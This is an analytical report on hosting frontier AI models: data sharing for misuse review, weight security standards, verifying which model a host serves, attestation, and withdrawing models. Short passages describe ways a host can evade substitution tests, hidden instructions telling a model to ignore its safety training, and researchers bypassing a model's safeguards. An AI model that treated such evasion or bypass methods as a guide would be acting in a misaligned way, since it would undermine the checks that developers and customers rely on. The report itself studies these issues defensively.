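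Customers still had reasons to object. Chris Farris, writing for the security research firm Securosis, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between customers and developers. Anthropic would now be a sub-processor, another company handling data on the customer's behalf. Customers in Europe would have to amend their data protection agreements and re-examine their legal basis for using the models. In another Reddit comment quoted by InfoQ, a health company said it could share patients' data only with companies that had signed a particular US privacy agreement, and that it had one with AWS but not with Anthropic.

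Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even if they store it abroad. The 30-day retention did create a new risk, wherever the data was, because when nobody keeps the prompts, neither company has anything to hand over. But the Act seems a weak reason to prefer AWS, which is American too.

AWS told customers that the data would leave its security boundary, but Anthropic's support pages indicated that, for Bedrock, the data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. Farris thought both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data where AWS stored it, but neither company had confirmed this in writing. A customer's lawyers would struggle to rely on two different accounts, so a licence should commit the developer and the host to a single description of who stores the data and who can read it.

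AWS's handling of the launch made things worse. A single command could turn on sharing for a whole account, and AWS did not warn security teams that the command existed. AWS logged the change outside the stream that customers' monitoring tools normally covered. Organisations could block the setting, but AWS described how in a part of its documentation that it had not announced. Customers were right to complain about these choices, whatever they thought of misuse review. Anthropic and AWS could have agreed to warn customers and publish the blocking control before the launch.

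The sharing condition was in force for three days before AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request, because of a US export control directive. By October, according to AWS, it was keeping the data for its own review and sharing none with Anthropic. This largely answers the objection about neutrality, but it leaves Anthropic relying on AWS to notice an unfamiliar attack and describe it well enough for Anthropic to fix the classifiers.

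In September 2026 Anthropic announced another solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers can keep their logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic runs the system that looks for misuse. They can also choose fully automated review, so no person reads the logs. Anthropic plans to support this on Bedrock, Google's platform and Microsoft Foundry as well as on its own services. The head of information security at Wells Fargo, a US bank that helped shape the product, said it gave the bank exactly what it had asked for.

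This division is sensible for a bank, whose main fear is losing control of confidential data. It is riskier with a customer who intends to misuse the model, because they could delete an incriminating log or withdraw the key before the detection system reads the log. A developer could address this by having the service write logs that the customer can't alter for 30 days, and refusing further requests whenever the detection system loses access. Automated review may also miss things a person would notice, so the most dangerous models might still need human reviewers.

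### Which security standard applies to a host

RAND's 2024 study of weight security set out five levels, defined by the attackers that each should keep out:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

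A large cloud company is hard to place on this list. It has more skilled engineers than most criminal groups, and it doesn't need to break in because it already has the machines. A host could keep out every criminal group and still leave the developer exposed to the host's own management. A licence that requires SL3 should therefore also specify whether the host's staff and executives count as attackers.

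Developers publish safety frameworks describing the security they intend to provide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a framework, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These are the developers' own promises, so a host has to meet the same standard only if the developer writes it into the contract between them.

Anthropic's policy used to address hosting by partners directly. Version 2.2 included the ASL-3 Security Standard, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. To meet the standard, Anthropic had to document how its models would satisfy every criterion, even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. It also planned independent tests by expert attackers and audits of a sample of its controls. The basic standard below ASL-3 already included regular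 reviews of suppliers' security.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has no clause on partners' environments. Anthropic no longer says publicly that it will document its partners' security, though it may well continue to do so. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and the officer in charge of the policy still reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships.

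For more dangerous capabilities, such as helping a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic now recommends security roughly at SL4 across the industry, but says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, contrast this with the old policy, under which Anthropic would have paused if it could not put the required protections in place.

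In the new version's recommendations for models that can automate AI research, Anthropic also includes an exception under which companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google and Anthropic both joined such a regime, Anthropic could follow the recommendation without protecting its weights from Google, which hosts them. That would be reasonable if the regime had inspectors and penalties, but much less so if members only had to sign a statement.

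### The dispute over Anthropic's standard

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Six months later, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Habryka argued that the company's use of cloud providers broke its own rules.

Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably not keeping its promise of strong protection against a list of attackers that included "corporate espionage teams", though he did not call the arrangement especially reckless. He reasoned that the weights were presumably in many ordinary data centres, since Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions and Microsoft had just announced that it would too. He thought that if a cloud executive ordered staff to steal the weights, they could falsify the access records and would not find it very hard to read the weights from a machine's memory. Anthropic's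 white paper with Pattern Labs listed protections that would make this harder, but he noted that most of them were not yet standard practice in data centres.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka reported that Clinton later wrote that a change of 14 May 2025 had dealt with the concern by removing "sophisticated insiders" from the standard's scope. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy. He was mainly worried about terrorists working alone or in small groups, and did not think theft by a cloud company added much to that risk at current capabilities.

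Both sides relied on the same document, version 2.2. Habryka quoted its list of attackers and a footnote about insiders, while Clinton and Karnofsky pointed to Anthropic's change to that footnote. Version 2.1 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised footnote defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights".

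Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and perhaps its contractors. Karnofsky thought it could also cover people at a partner company, and cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that a thief needs only access to the machines, whether or not that access is authorised.

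Karnofsky then clarified that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and said he was unsure why Anthropic had worded the footnote more broadly. In his view, the standard did protect against a partner's employees who could reach the machines but had no permission to access the weights. He believed Anthropic met the standard, though he said he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners.

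The choice of definition changes who the standard covers:

| Person | Only Anthropic's people are insiders | Anyone with access to the machines is an insider | Only people with authorised access to the weights are insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with permission to access the weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cloud technician who can open the server | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
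| Cloud executive who orders a theft but has no permission to access the weights | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered |

"Covered" here means that Anthropic had promised to protect the weights from that person.

Habryka has the better argument about the wording. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and justified the change by saying that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of theft. That reasoning is hard to apply to the staff of three cloud companies. An early Anthropic post on security also described time-limited access as something an employee requests from a coworker, which suggests that the phrase first described a practice within one company.

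The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic broke its promise. Habryka inferred the cloud providers' weaknesses from general practice, and Anthropic may have negotiated stronger protections that it can't describe. Later attacks such as DDRop support Habryka's technical premise, but nobody has shown that they work on the machines that serve Claude.

Anthropic replaced the disputed text in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Other developers can avoid the same argument if their licences define people by what they can access rather than by who employs them. For example, a standard could cover "anyone who can open, administer or redirect traffic from a machine that holds readable weights" and list any exceptions by job title.

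### What the law and the White House accord require

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk must give adequate cybersecurity protection to the model and to its physical infrastructure. A developer can't avoid this duty by putting the model in somebody else's building. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, has more detail. Signatories commit to:

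- state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders
- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encrypt the weights in transit and in storage
- use confidential computing where appropriate
- limit and inspect physical access to data centres.

Signatories can choose other measures if these achieve the same objectives. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within five days if the incident is a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights. A developer can hardly do any of this for weights held by a host unless the host supplies the information. If the host also has five days to tell the developer, the developer's own deadline could pass before it starts investigating, although that deadline may start only when the developer learns of the breach. A licence that required the host to tell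 the developer within 24 hours would leave more time.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025), requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. Each violation of the law can carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

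Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It also wrote a separate compliance framework, which it says covers the protection of its weights. A dispute like Habryka's would therefore matter more legally if it concerned the framework's wording.

Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal framework under which any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights would count. That is also a better trigger for a hosting licence, because the search for the thief should start before the stolen model hurts anyone.

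The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest hosts. None of the reported terms specifically covers model weights held by a host. An auditor who examined Anthropic's controls but couldn't see AWS's would miss many of the machines that hold Anthropic's weights, so Anthropic would need a right of audit in its contract with AWS.

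These measures all place their duties mainly on the company that develops the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models and may have similar duties for their own, but these don't cover a rival's weights. The developer therefore has to pass its duties on to the host by contract. European privacy law already works this way for personal data. A company that processes data for a customer has to impose the same obligations on any sub-processor, and remains liable to the customer if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

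### Symantec and its partners

Certificate authorities have had a similar rule for years, and the collapse of Symantec's certificate business shows what can happen when one delegates without proper supervision. Symantec, one of the largest authorities, let several outside companies check applicants' identities and have its systems issue certificates. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer reported suspicious certificates, including some for example.com that the domain's owner had never requested. Symantec traced the problem to CrossCert, a partner in South Korea.

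Symantec first identified 127 affected certificates. In March, engineers at Google said that the investigation had grown to at least 30,000, issued over several years. They also said that Symantec had let at least four companies issue certificates without adequate oversight. Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated and said that the 127 certificates had harmed no one. The numbers differed because Google counted every certificate that Symantec could no longer vouch for after relying on those companies, not only those shown to be wrong.

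Symantec ended the partner programme, but browser makers did not accept that the fault lay with the partners. Google and Mozilla announced that their browsers would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec's existing systems. Chrome stopped trusting the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. By then Symantec had sold the business to DigiCert, a competitor. Many websites had to replace certificates that had nothing wrong with them.

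The CA/Browser Forum's rules let a CA and its delegate decide between themselves who pays for a mistake, but the CA remains as responsible for the delegate's work as if it had done the work itself. A developer could promise its customers and regulators that it will take the same responsibility for its host's work. It could still recover its losses from the host under the licence, but it couldn't excuse a missing safeguard by saying that AWS or Google was supposed to run it.

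The promise would be harder to enforce for models than for certificates. A few browser makers could end Symantec's business because every website needed their approval. No similar group can make a model stop working for customers who are content with it, so enforcement would depend on regulators, courts and customers willing to leave.

The Forum also no longer lets CAs delegate the job of checking that an applicant controls a domain. If that check is wrong, the certificate is worthless, however careful everyone else was. A developer could likewise keep a few decisions for itself, such as which software may decrypt its weights and which customers may use a model with fewer safeguards.

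## Checking which model a host serves

A developer that takes responsibility for a host's work needs to know that the host is running the right model. Customers need to know this too, but all they receive is text. A host could save money by replacing the model it advertises with a smaller one or a compressed copy. It could also do this for only some requests, perhaps when its machines are busy.

A valid web certificate proves which domain the customer has reached, but not which model produces the answers. A host's API (the address where programs send their requests) could return answers from any model over the same secure connection. Similarly, a browser can't tell whether a site's owner or a CDN is answering with the owner's key.

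There are four main ways to check the model itself:

| Check | What the checker does | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | Looks for statistical differences between the host's answers and a trusted copy's | Ordinary customer access, and a trusted copy or service |
| Recomputing outputs | Runs the host's answers back through the model to see whether it would have chosen the same words | The weights and, usually, the host's random seed |
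| Vendor test suite | Gives every host the same tasks and compares the scores | Customer access and the developer's own scores |
| Attestation | Checks a signed hash of the weights that the host loaded | Special hardware and the host's cooperation |

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Models choose their words partly at random, so one model will usually give two different answers to the same prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole sets of answers. They used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. They then counted how often two answers to the same prompt had the same token in the same position, and calculated

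D = (average matches between two of the host's answers) + (average matches between two of the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average matches between one answer from each).

If both sources run the same model, D should be close to zero. The researchers repeatedly drew both sets of answers from the trusted copy to measure how much D varies by chance. They set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

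In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for copies that were compressed or carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. A version that compared characters instead of tokens caught every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of the swaps between some closely related Llama models.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model at one host) that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so the team could run its own trusted copies. It flagged 11 endpoints as different from those copies. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together passed every test, and the paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded that company. The services have probably changed a lot since then, but the study showed that an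 outsider could run such an audit for less than a dollar.

### How many answers to collect

Suppose a developer tests 31 honest endpoints once each, with 250 answers per endpoint. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the developer would expect 31 × 0.05 = 1.55 false alarms. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80%. Lowering the rate to 1% reduces that chance to about 27%, which is still high if an alarm leads to a public accusation.

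For the commercial audit, Gao and colleagues used the 1% rate, repeated the test on ten samples, and flagged an endpoint only if it failed at least five times. If the ten results are independent, an honest endpoint has about a one in 40 million chance of being flagged. Repeating the test requires 2,500 answers per endpoint instead of 250.

Repeating the test also changes how often the developer catches a dishonest host. If a single test detects a substitution 77.4% of the time, the five-out-of-ten rule detects it 99% of the time. But if a single test detects a substitution only 30% of the time, the rule detects it 15% of the time. A developer looking for subtle changes would do better to put all 2,500 answers into one larger test.

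### Why output tests miss some hosts and accuse others

Repeating a test makes an honest host less likely to fail by chance, but it doesn't help when a harmless difference shows up every time. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the older test always flagged one host's copy of a Mistral model. The host left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the copy only 21% of the time.

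The paper's own test sends each question to the host once and ranks the answer among 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, the host's answers should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The missing space didn't distort this test's results, and the test reliably detected hidden instructions telling a model to ignore its safety training. But it missed most copies compressed to 8 bits per weight. It also requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

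A dishonest host can avoid detection by substituting the model only some of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a large Llama model and its 8-bit copy. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the mixture about as often as it would falsely flag an honest host. A host might also recognise the test, for example from a repeated prompt, and answer it with the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent this by using real users' questions and asking each only once.

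Simpler checks did worse. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the original models' writing from their compressed copies' writing, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name revealed at best its family and developer, and a host can instruct a model to give a different name. Standard benchmarks were also little help in detecting compression, because the original and compressed models had such similar scores. On one science test, a compressed Llama model even scored higher than the original.

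Newer work tries to separate substitution from a host's ordinary choices. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that hosts choose settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and usually don't document them. Comparing a host with one reference setup can mistake those choices for a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged 78% of substitutions with a different base model and only 8% of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61% of cases where the same model was switched between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, which isn't substitution, though a customer who paid for more reasoning would want to know about it.

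### Recomputing the host's answers

Someone who has the weights can check a host's answers token by token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, used the fact that the randomness in a model's answers comes from a seed, a number from which software generates all the random values it needs. For each possible token i, common serving software calculates

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random value produced from the seed. It then picks the token with the highest z. A checker with the same weights, settings and seed should nearly always pick the same token, and in the experiments this happened more than 98% of the time.

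When the two tokens differ, the checker measures how far the host's token falls below its own choice. A tiny gap probably comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends on the chips, the software and how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one model, with the random element turned off, produced 80 different answers.

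The method averages the gaps over many tokens. With 300 tokens, it separated a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from honest copies almost perfectly. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of only the stored record of the conversation. Once the researchers allowed for honest hosts using different chips, the standard version couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 for one model, even with 10,000 tokens. They had left one honest setup out of that comparison because its differences were as large as those caused by some compression. Whoever runs the check therefore has to decide in advance which differences are acceptable.

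The developer of a closed model can use this method, though customers can't. The developer could sign up with the host as an ordinary customer, send its own prompts and recompute the answers, without reading anyone else's data. The host's API would have to let customers choose the seed, unless the developer set the temperature to zero. But a dishonest host could then pass the check by using the genuine model only for requests at that temperature.

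Checking a random selection of real requests would be harder to evade, but someone would have to read customers' prompts, which customers objected to when Fable 5 launched on Bedrock. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a method that avoids this. The host records intermediate results for each request, and the customer picks part of the calculation to repeat inside protected hardware. The customer can then check a closed model without seeing its weights.

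### Moonshot's tests of Kimi hosts

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies host them. After complaints about the quality of some of these services, Moonshot began testing them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and checks whether the model calls a tool, such as a search program, in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service. It combines missed and unnecessary calls into a single score, F1, and counts how many calls have a valid format.

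In November 2025, the pass mark for the K2 Thinking model was an F1 score of 73%. Moonshot's own service had averaged 76% when compared with itself and never scored below 75.81%. Novita (72.22%) and Chutes (68.10%) failed. The pass mark for an older Kimi model was 80%, which Groq (69.52%) and Nebius (50.60%) missed. Together passed, but only 72% of its tool calls had a valid format, compared with all of Groq's.

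Moonshot AI chose the pass marks by judgement, so they have no known false alarm rate. Its own results varied so little that even Novita's narrow failure was probably more than bad luck. Moonshot has also published half of the test requests, so a dishonest host could recognise those and send them to a better copy of the model.

Moonshot AI has since released a broader set of six checks, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. They include reading text in images, long mathematics problems and programming tasks. The full set takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight AI chips each. Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before customers notice them, and plans to publish a regular ranking.

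### Telling a fault from fraud

Many of the bad results had innocent causes. Moonshot found that a significant portion of the complaints about K2 Thinking came from people using the wrong settings. In a test described in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran genuine Kimi weights on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. In the worst of three bugs, the software left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model carried on writing the conversation. After fixes by the engineer and Moonshot, it made about 1,000 valid calls. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't in the request, which Moonshot's own service blocks.

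A test that saw only the first result might have concluded that the host was using a much weaker model. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem when they checked five hosts of a small Llama model. Groq and SiliconFlow were close to what they advertised, and the other three differed more. But two of those, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older conversation format, which probably explained much of the difference. Developers make such mistakes too. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's own service that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and went unnoticed for weeks in 2025.

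A failed check should therefore start an investigation, and the developer should first ask the host for its exact software and settings. The developer can also run a well-known test alongside questions that look like ordinary traffic. A fault will usually affect both, so a host that passes the well-known test but fails the ordinary questions may be recognising the test. If the host can't explain the difference, the developer can use whatever audit rights the licence provides.

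### Unofficial resellers

Some services sell access to closed models without the developer's permission, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified 17 of these "shadow APIs" and found them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who disclosed little about themselves ran 15 of the 17. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

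The team tested eight models at each of three resellers, a total of 24 endpoints. They used a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. They could collect the known models' answers from the developers' official services, so they didn't need the weights. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. In a controlled trial, the tool had wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while a version of Gao and colleagues' test had wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

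At a 3% error rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so errors of that kind can't explain all 11 failures. But some of the matches look odd. One reseller's GPT-4o mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5, though a reseller trying to save money would hardly substitute a larger model. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small model with published weights. Yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service on a hard mathematics competition, which a model that small could hardly do. The tool may have picked the nearest model it knew when the real one was missing from its list. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't prove which model is running or what the seller intended.

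Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show the opposite problem. The fingerprint matched at all three resellers, but accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% on Google's service. The researchers suspect that the resellers were using the real model with its reasoning turned down or off. Price had no clear relationship with the loss of accuracy.

The developer never gave these resellers weights or a licence, so they are not hosts in the usual sense. It can close the accounts they use to reach its service, but that won't stop a reseller that answers with some other model, because it doesn't need an account.

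### Attesting the weights

The remaining check doesn't depend on the model's answers, because approved software on an attested machine can also measure the weights. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the system hashes the weights when it starts and signs the hash, which the customer compares with the hash of the expected model. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) puts the expected hashes in the approved software, which loads only weights that match.

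Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this check detects even the 8-bit compression that output tests miss, and it has practically no false alarms. But it covers only what the system measures, so a host could load the right weights and still add hidden instructions or reduce the model's reasoning, unless the report includes those settings. *Trusted Model Environment* therefore also ties each answer to the model, the input and the fixed instructions that produced it.

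That link to each answer also makes it harder for a host to show customers a report from one machine while sending their requests to another, though it doesn't help if the host can forge reports.

The greater obstacle now is that customers of the big services can't get such reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon Bedrock offered attested inference through its API, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document offering it. The paper estimated that, if required to offer it, companies could comply within two to three years, since the hardware already exists.

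### Public logs of authorised hosts

A customer who receives a hash still needs to know which hash is correct and whether the developer has authorised the host. Certificate transparency, the system of public logs in which CAs record new certificates, offers a partial precedent. It is designed so that nobody can remove or change an entry undetected. Chrome and some other browsers reject a certificate without signed evidence that a log has accepted it. A domain's owner can search the logs for certificates that the owner did not request.

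A developer could similarly log each host's web address, the models it may serve, the hashes of their weights, and when its permission starts and ends. The customer's software could look up the host before sending a prompt. This would give customers some of the visibility that DeCerts are meant to give browsers. It would also expose a reseller that falsely claimed to be authorised and make it harder for a developer to add a host secretly.

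Compressed copies need their own entries because their hashes differ from the original's. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a method in which protected hardware compresses the model and then publishes a signed statement in a log, linking the two hashes. A customer could then tell an approved compressed copy from one the host made itself.

But an entry would show only that a host may serve a model, not that it did so for a particular request. An authorised host could secretly use a cheaper model without its log entry changing, so customers would also need attestation or output tests. Like any list of authorised hosts, the log also wouldn't stop people from knowingly using a stolen copy or an unofficial reseller.

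Publishing a list of every building that holds a developer's weights could also help thieves find the weights. The log should include the web address that customers connect to, and the developer should keep the locations of the copies in its private records.

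## Withdrawing a host's permission and responding to a leak

A public log can record that a host's permission has ended, but it can't make the host stop serving the model. Website owners have a similar problem when they want to end a certificate early. The owner asks the CA to revoke it, but browsers still have to check for the revocation and refuse the certificate, and for years many didn't.

### Why revocation often failed

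CAs have two main ways to tell browsers about revoked certificates. One is a revocation list, a signed file containing the serial numbers of revoked certificates. According to *Trust Issue(r)s*, by Cerenius, Kaller and colleagues, CAs update these lists every 24 hours, and a list can have several hundred thousand entries. The other is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a browser ask the CA about a single certificate. The answer is more up to date, but the browser has to wait for it, and the CA learns which site the person is visiting.

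Browser makers also had to decide what to do when a CA didn't answer a status check. Most browsers connected anyway, because otherwise a fault at one large CA could make all its customers' sites unreachable. In 2012 Adam Langley of Google compared these checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because an attacker who can intercept a visitor's connection to example.com can usually block the status check too.

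Revocation also depends on people asking for it. Three weeks after the announcement of Heartbleed, owners had replaced fewer than 27% of the vulnerable certificates that researchers had identified, and CAs had revoked fewer than 13%. Hosts that managed certificates for their customers were slower than owners at first, but more thorough in the end. Some owners got a new certificate but kept the old key, which did nothing to stop anyone who had stolen it.

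Servers may also keep using a certificate after the CA has revoked it. Cerenius and colleagues studied certificates due to expire in March 2020 and saw 7% of the revoked ones in use after their revocation. They estimated the true share as at least 24%, treating the appearance of a replacement as a sign that the old certificate was no longer in use. The rate was highest among certificates revoked because of a compromised key. However, the researchers could find revocation dates for only 3,768 certificates, about a tenth of the revoked ones and none of them from Let's Encrypt, so the percentages may not hold for the web as a whole.

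Browsers have since moved away from asking CAs during a visit whether a certificate has been revoked. Chrome relies mainly on a short list of important revocations that Google compiles and sends to users. Since 2025, Firefox has downloaded a compressed record of nearly all revoked certificates, which it can check without contacting anyone. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. Firefox's method fixes the delay and the loss of privacy, but it can't help if nobody tells the CA about a stolen key.

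### Shorter lifetimes

A certificate expires without anyone having to send a message, because it contains its own expiry date. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which shortened certificate lifetimes, calls browsers' enforcement of expiry "incredibly reliable" and says that relying on revocation alone is untenable. All four browser makers that voted supported the ballot, as did 25 CAs. Five CAs abstained, and no one voted against it.

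The ballot also limits how long a CA can reuse an earlier check that an applicant controls a domain. This matters when a customer leaves a host, because the host may be able to get one more certificate without passing a new check. If V is the maximum lifetime and R is the reuse period, the host could have a valid certificate for up to R + V days after the last check. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out the schedule for lifetimes:

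| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime (V) | Reuse of a domain check (R) | Longest gap (R + V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The last column assumes that the host can't pass another check of domain control. If the owner leaves in place a domain record that lets the old host prove control, the host could get new certificates indefinitely, however short their lifetimes.

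Some owners already use much shorter-lived certificates. Since January 2026, any Let's Encrypt user has been able to choose certificates valid for 160 hours, just over six days (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because many owners have not fully automated their renewals. As of July 2026, 90 days was still the default and the lifetime of the vast majority of its certificates (Let's Encrypt, *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*). Let's Encrypt will cut its maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

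### Four ways to withdraw a model

Withdrawing a model is more complicated than letting a certificate expire. It can take four separate acts, and confirming that a host has done one gives little evidence that it has done the others.

| Act | Who can do it | Best evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new requests | Whoever runs the service | Timed test requests from outside | Other regions, model names or private access |
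| End running copies | The serving program, or the host by cutting the power | A signed final message from each machine | Machines missing from the developer's list |
| Delete stored copies | The host, or the developer if it can destroy the decryption key | Key records, a list of copies, inspections | Hidden copies, or a key that leaked earlier |
| Recover leaked copies | Courts, police and websites | Seized machines and removal notices | Every copy that nobody has found |

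Stopping new requests is the easiest part of a withdrawal to check, since anyone with an account can try the model. But a refused request shows only that the model is unavailable to that account, in that region and under that name. The host's own staff might still be using it through an internal address.

Outside tests can't show whether a copy of the model has been deleted or is just idle, because customers get no answers in either case. If the host holds the weights under a lease, the developer can refuse to renew it, and the approved program can send a signed message once it has erased its memory. The developer then compares these messages with its list of machines. A machine that crashed won't have sent one, so the host has to account for it separately.

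Deletion is simplest if the host only ever had encrypted weights. The developer can destroy the data key for that host's copies, which makes them all unreadable at once, including any forgotten backups. The developer can confirm the key's destruction in its own key service, without taking the host's word. This doesn't work if somebody copied the key earlier, or if the key service ran on the host's machines and the host kept a backup of the key.

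A host that has held readable weights must erase every disk they were on. The usual proof is a signed certificate of destruction, a promise that a court can punish the host for breaking. Computer scientists have devised a stricter test called a proof of secure erasure. The checker fills all of a device's memory with random data and then requires the device to prove that it still holds all of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has no room left for anything else.

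For a server with 30 TB of storage and a 10 Gbit/s connection, sending the random data would take 30 × 10¹² × 8 / 10¹⁰ = 24,000 seconds, or about 6.7 hours. That is practical for one server, but the checker has to know how much storage the server has and make sure the server can't get help from another machine. Passing the check also wouldn't show that nobody had copied the weights elsewhere earlier.

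Recovering a leaked copy may be impossible for the same reason. Seizing a thief's computer doesn't remove copies held elsewhere, and police may not know how many other people have downloaded the weights. Recovery is realistic only if investigators reach the thief before the weights have spread and can trace everything the thief did with them.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and its hosts had to stop new requests to two models at very short notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the models launched. The directive ordered Anthropic to suspend access by all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

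Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Claude's hosts, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

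The best evidence of the shutdown comes from a user, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who noted in *13th June 2026* at 9:01 pm that he could still use Fable 5. He ran a script that sent a greeting to Anthropic's API about once a minute. It got its last answer just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the directive.

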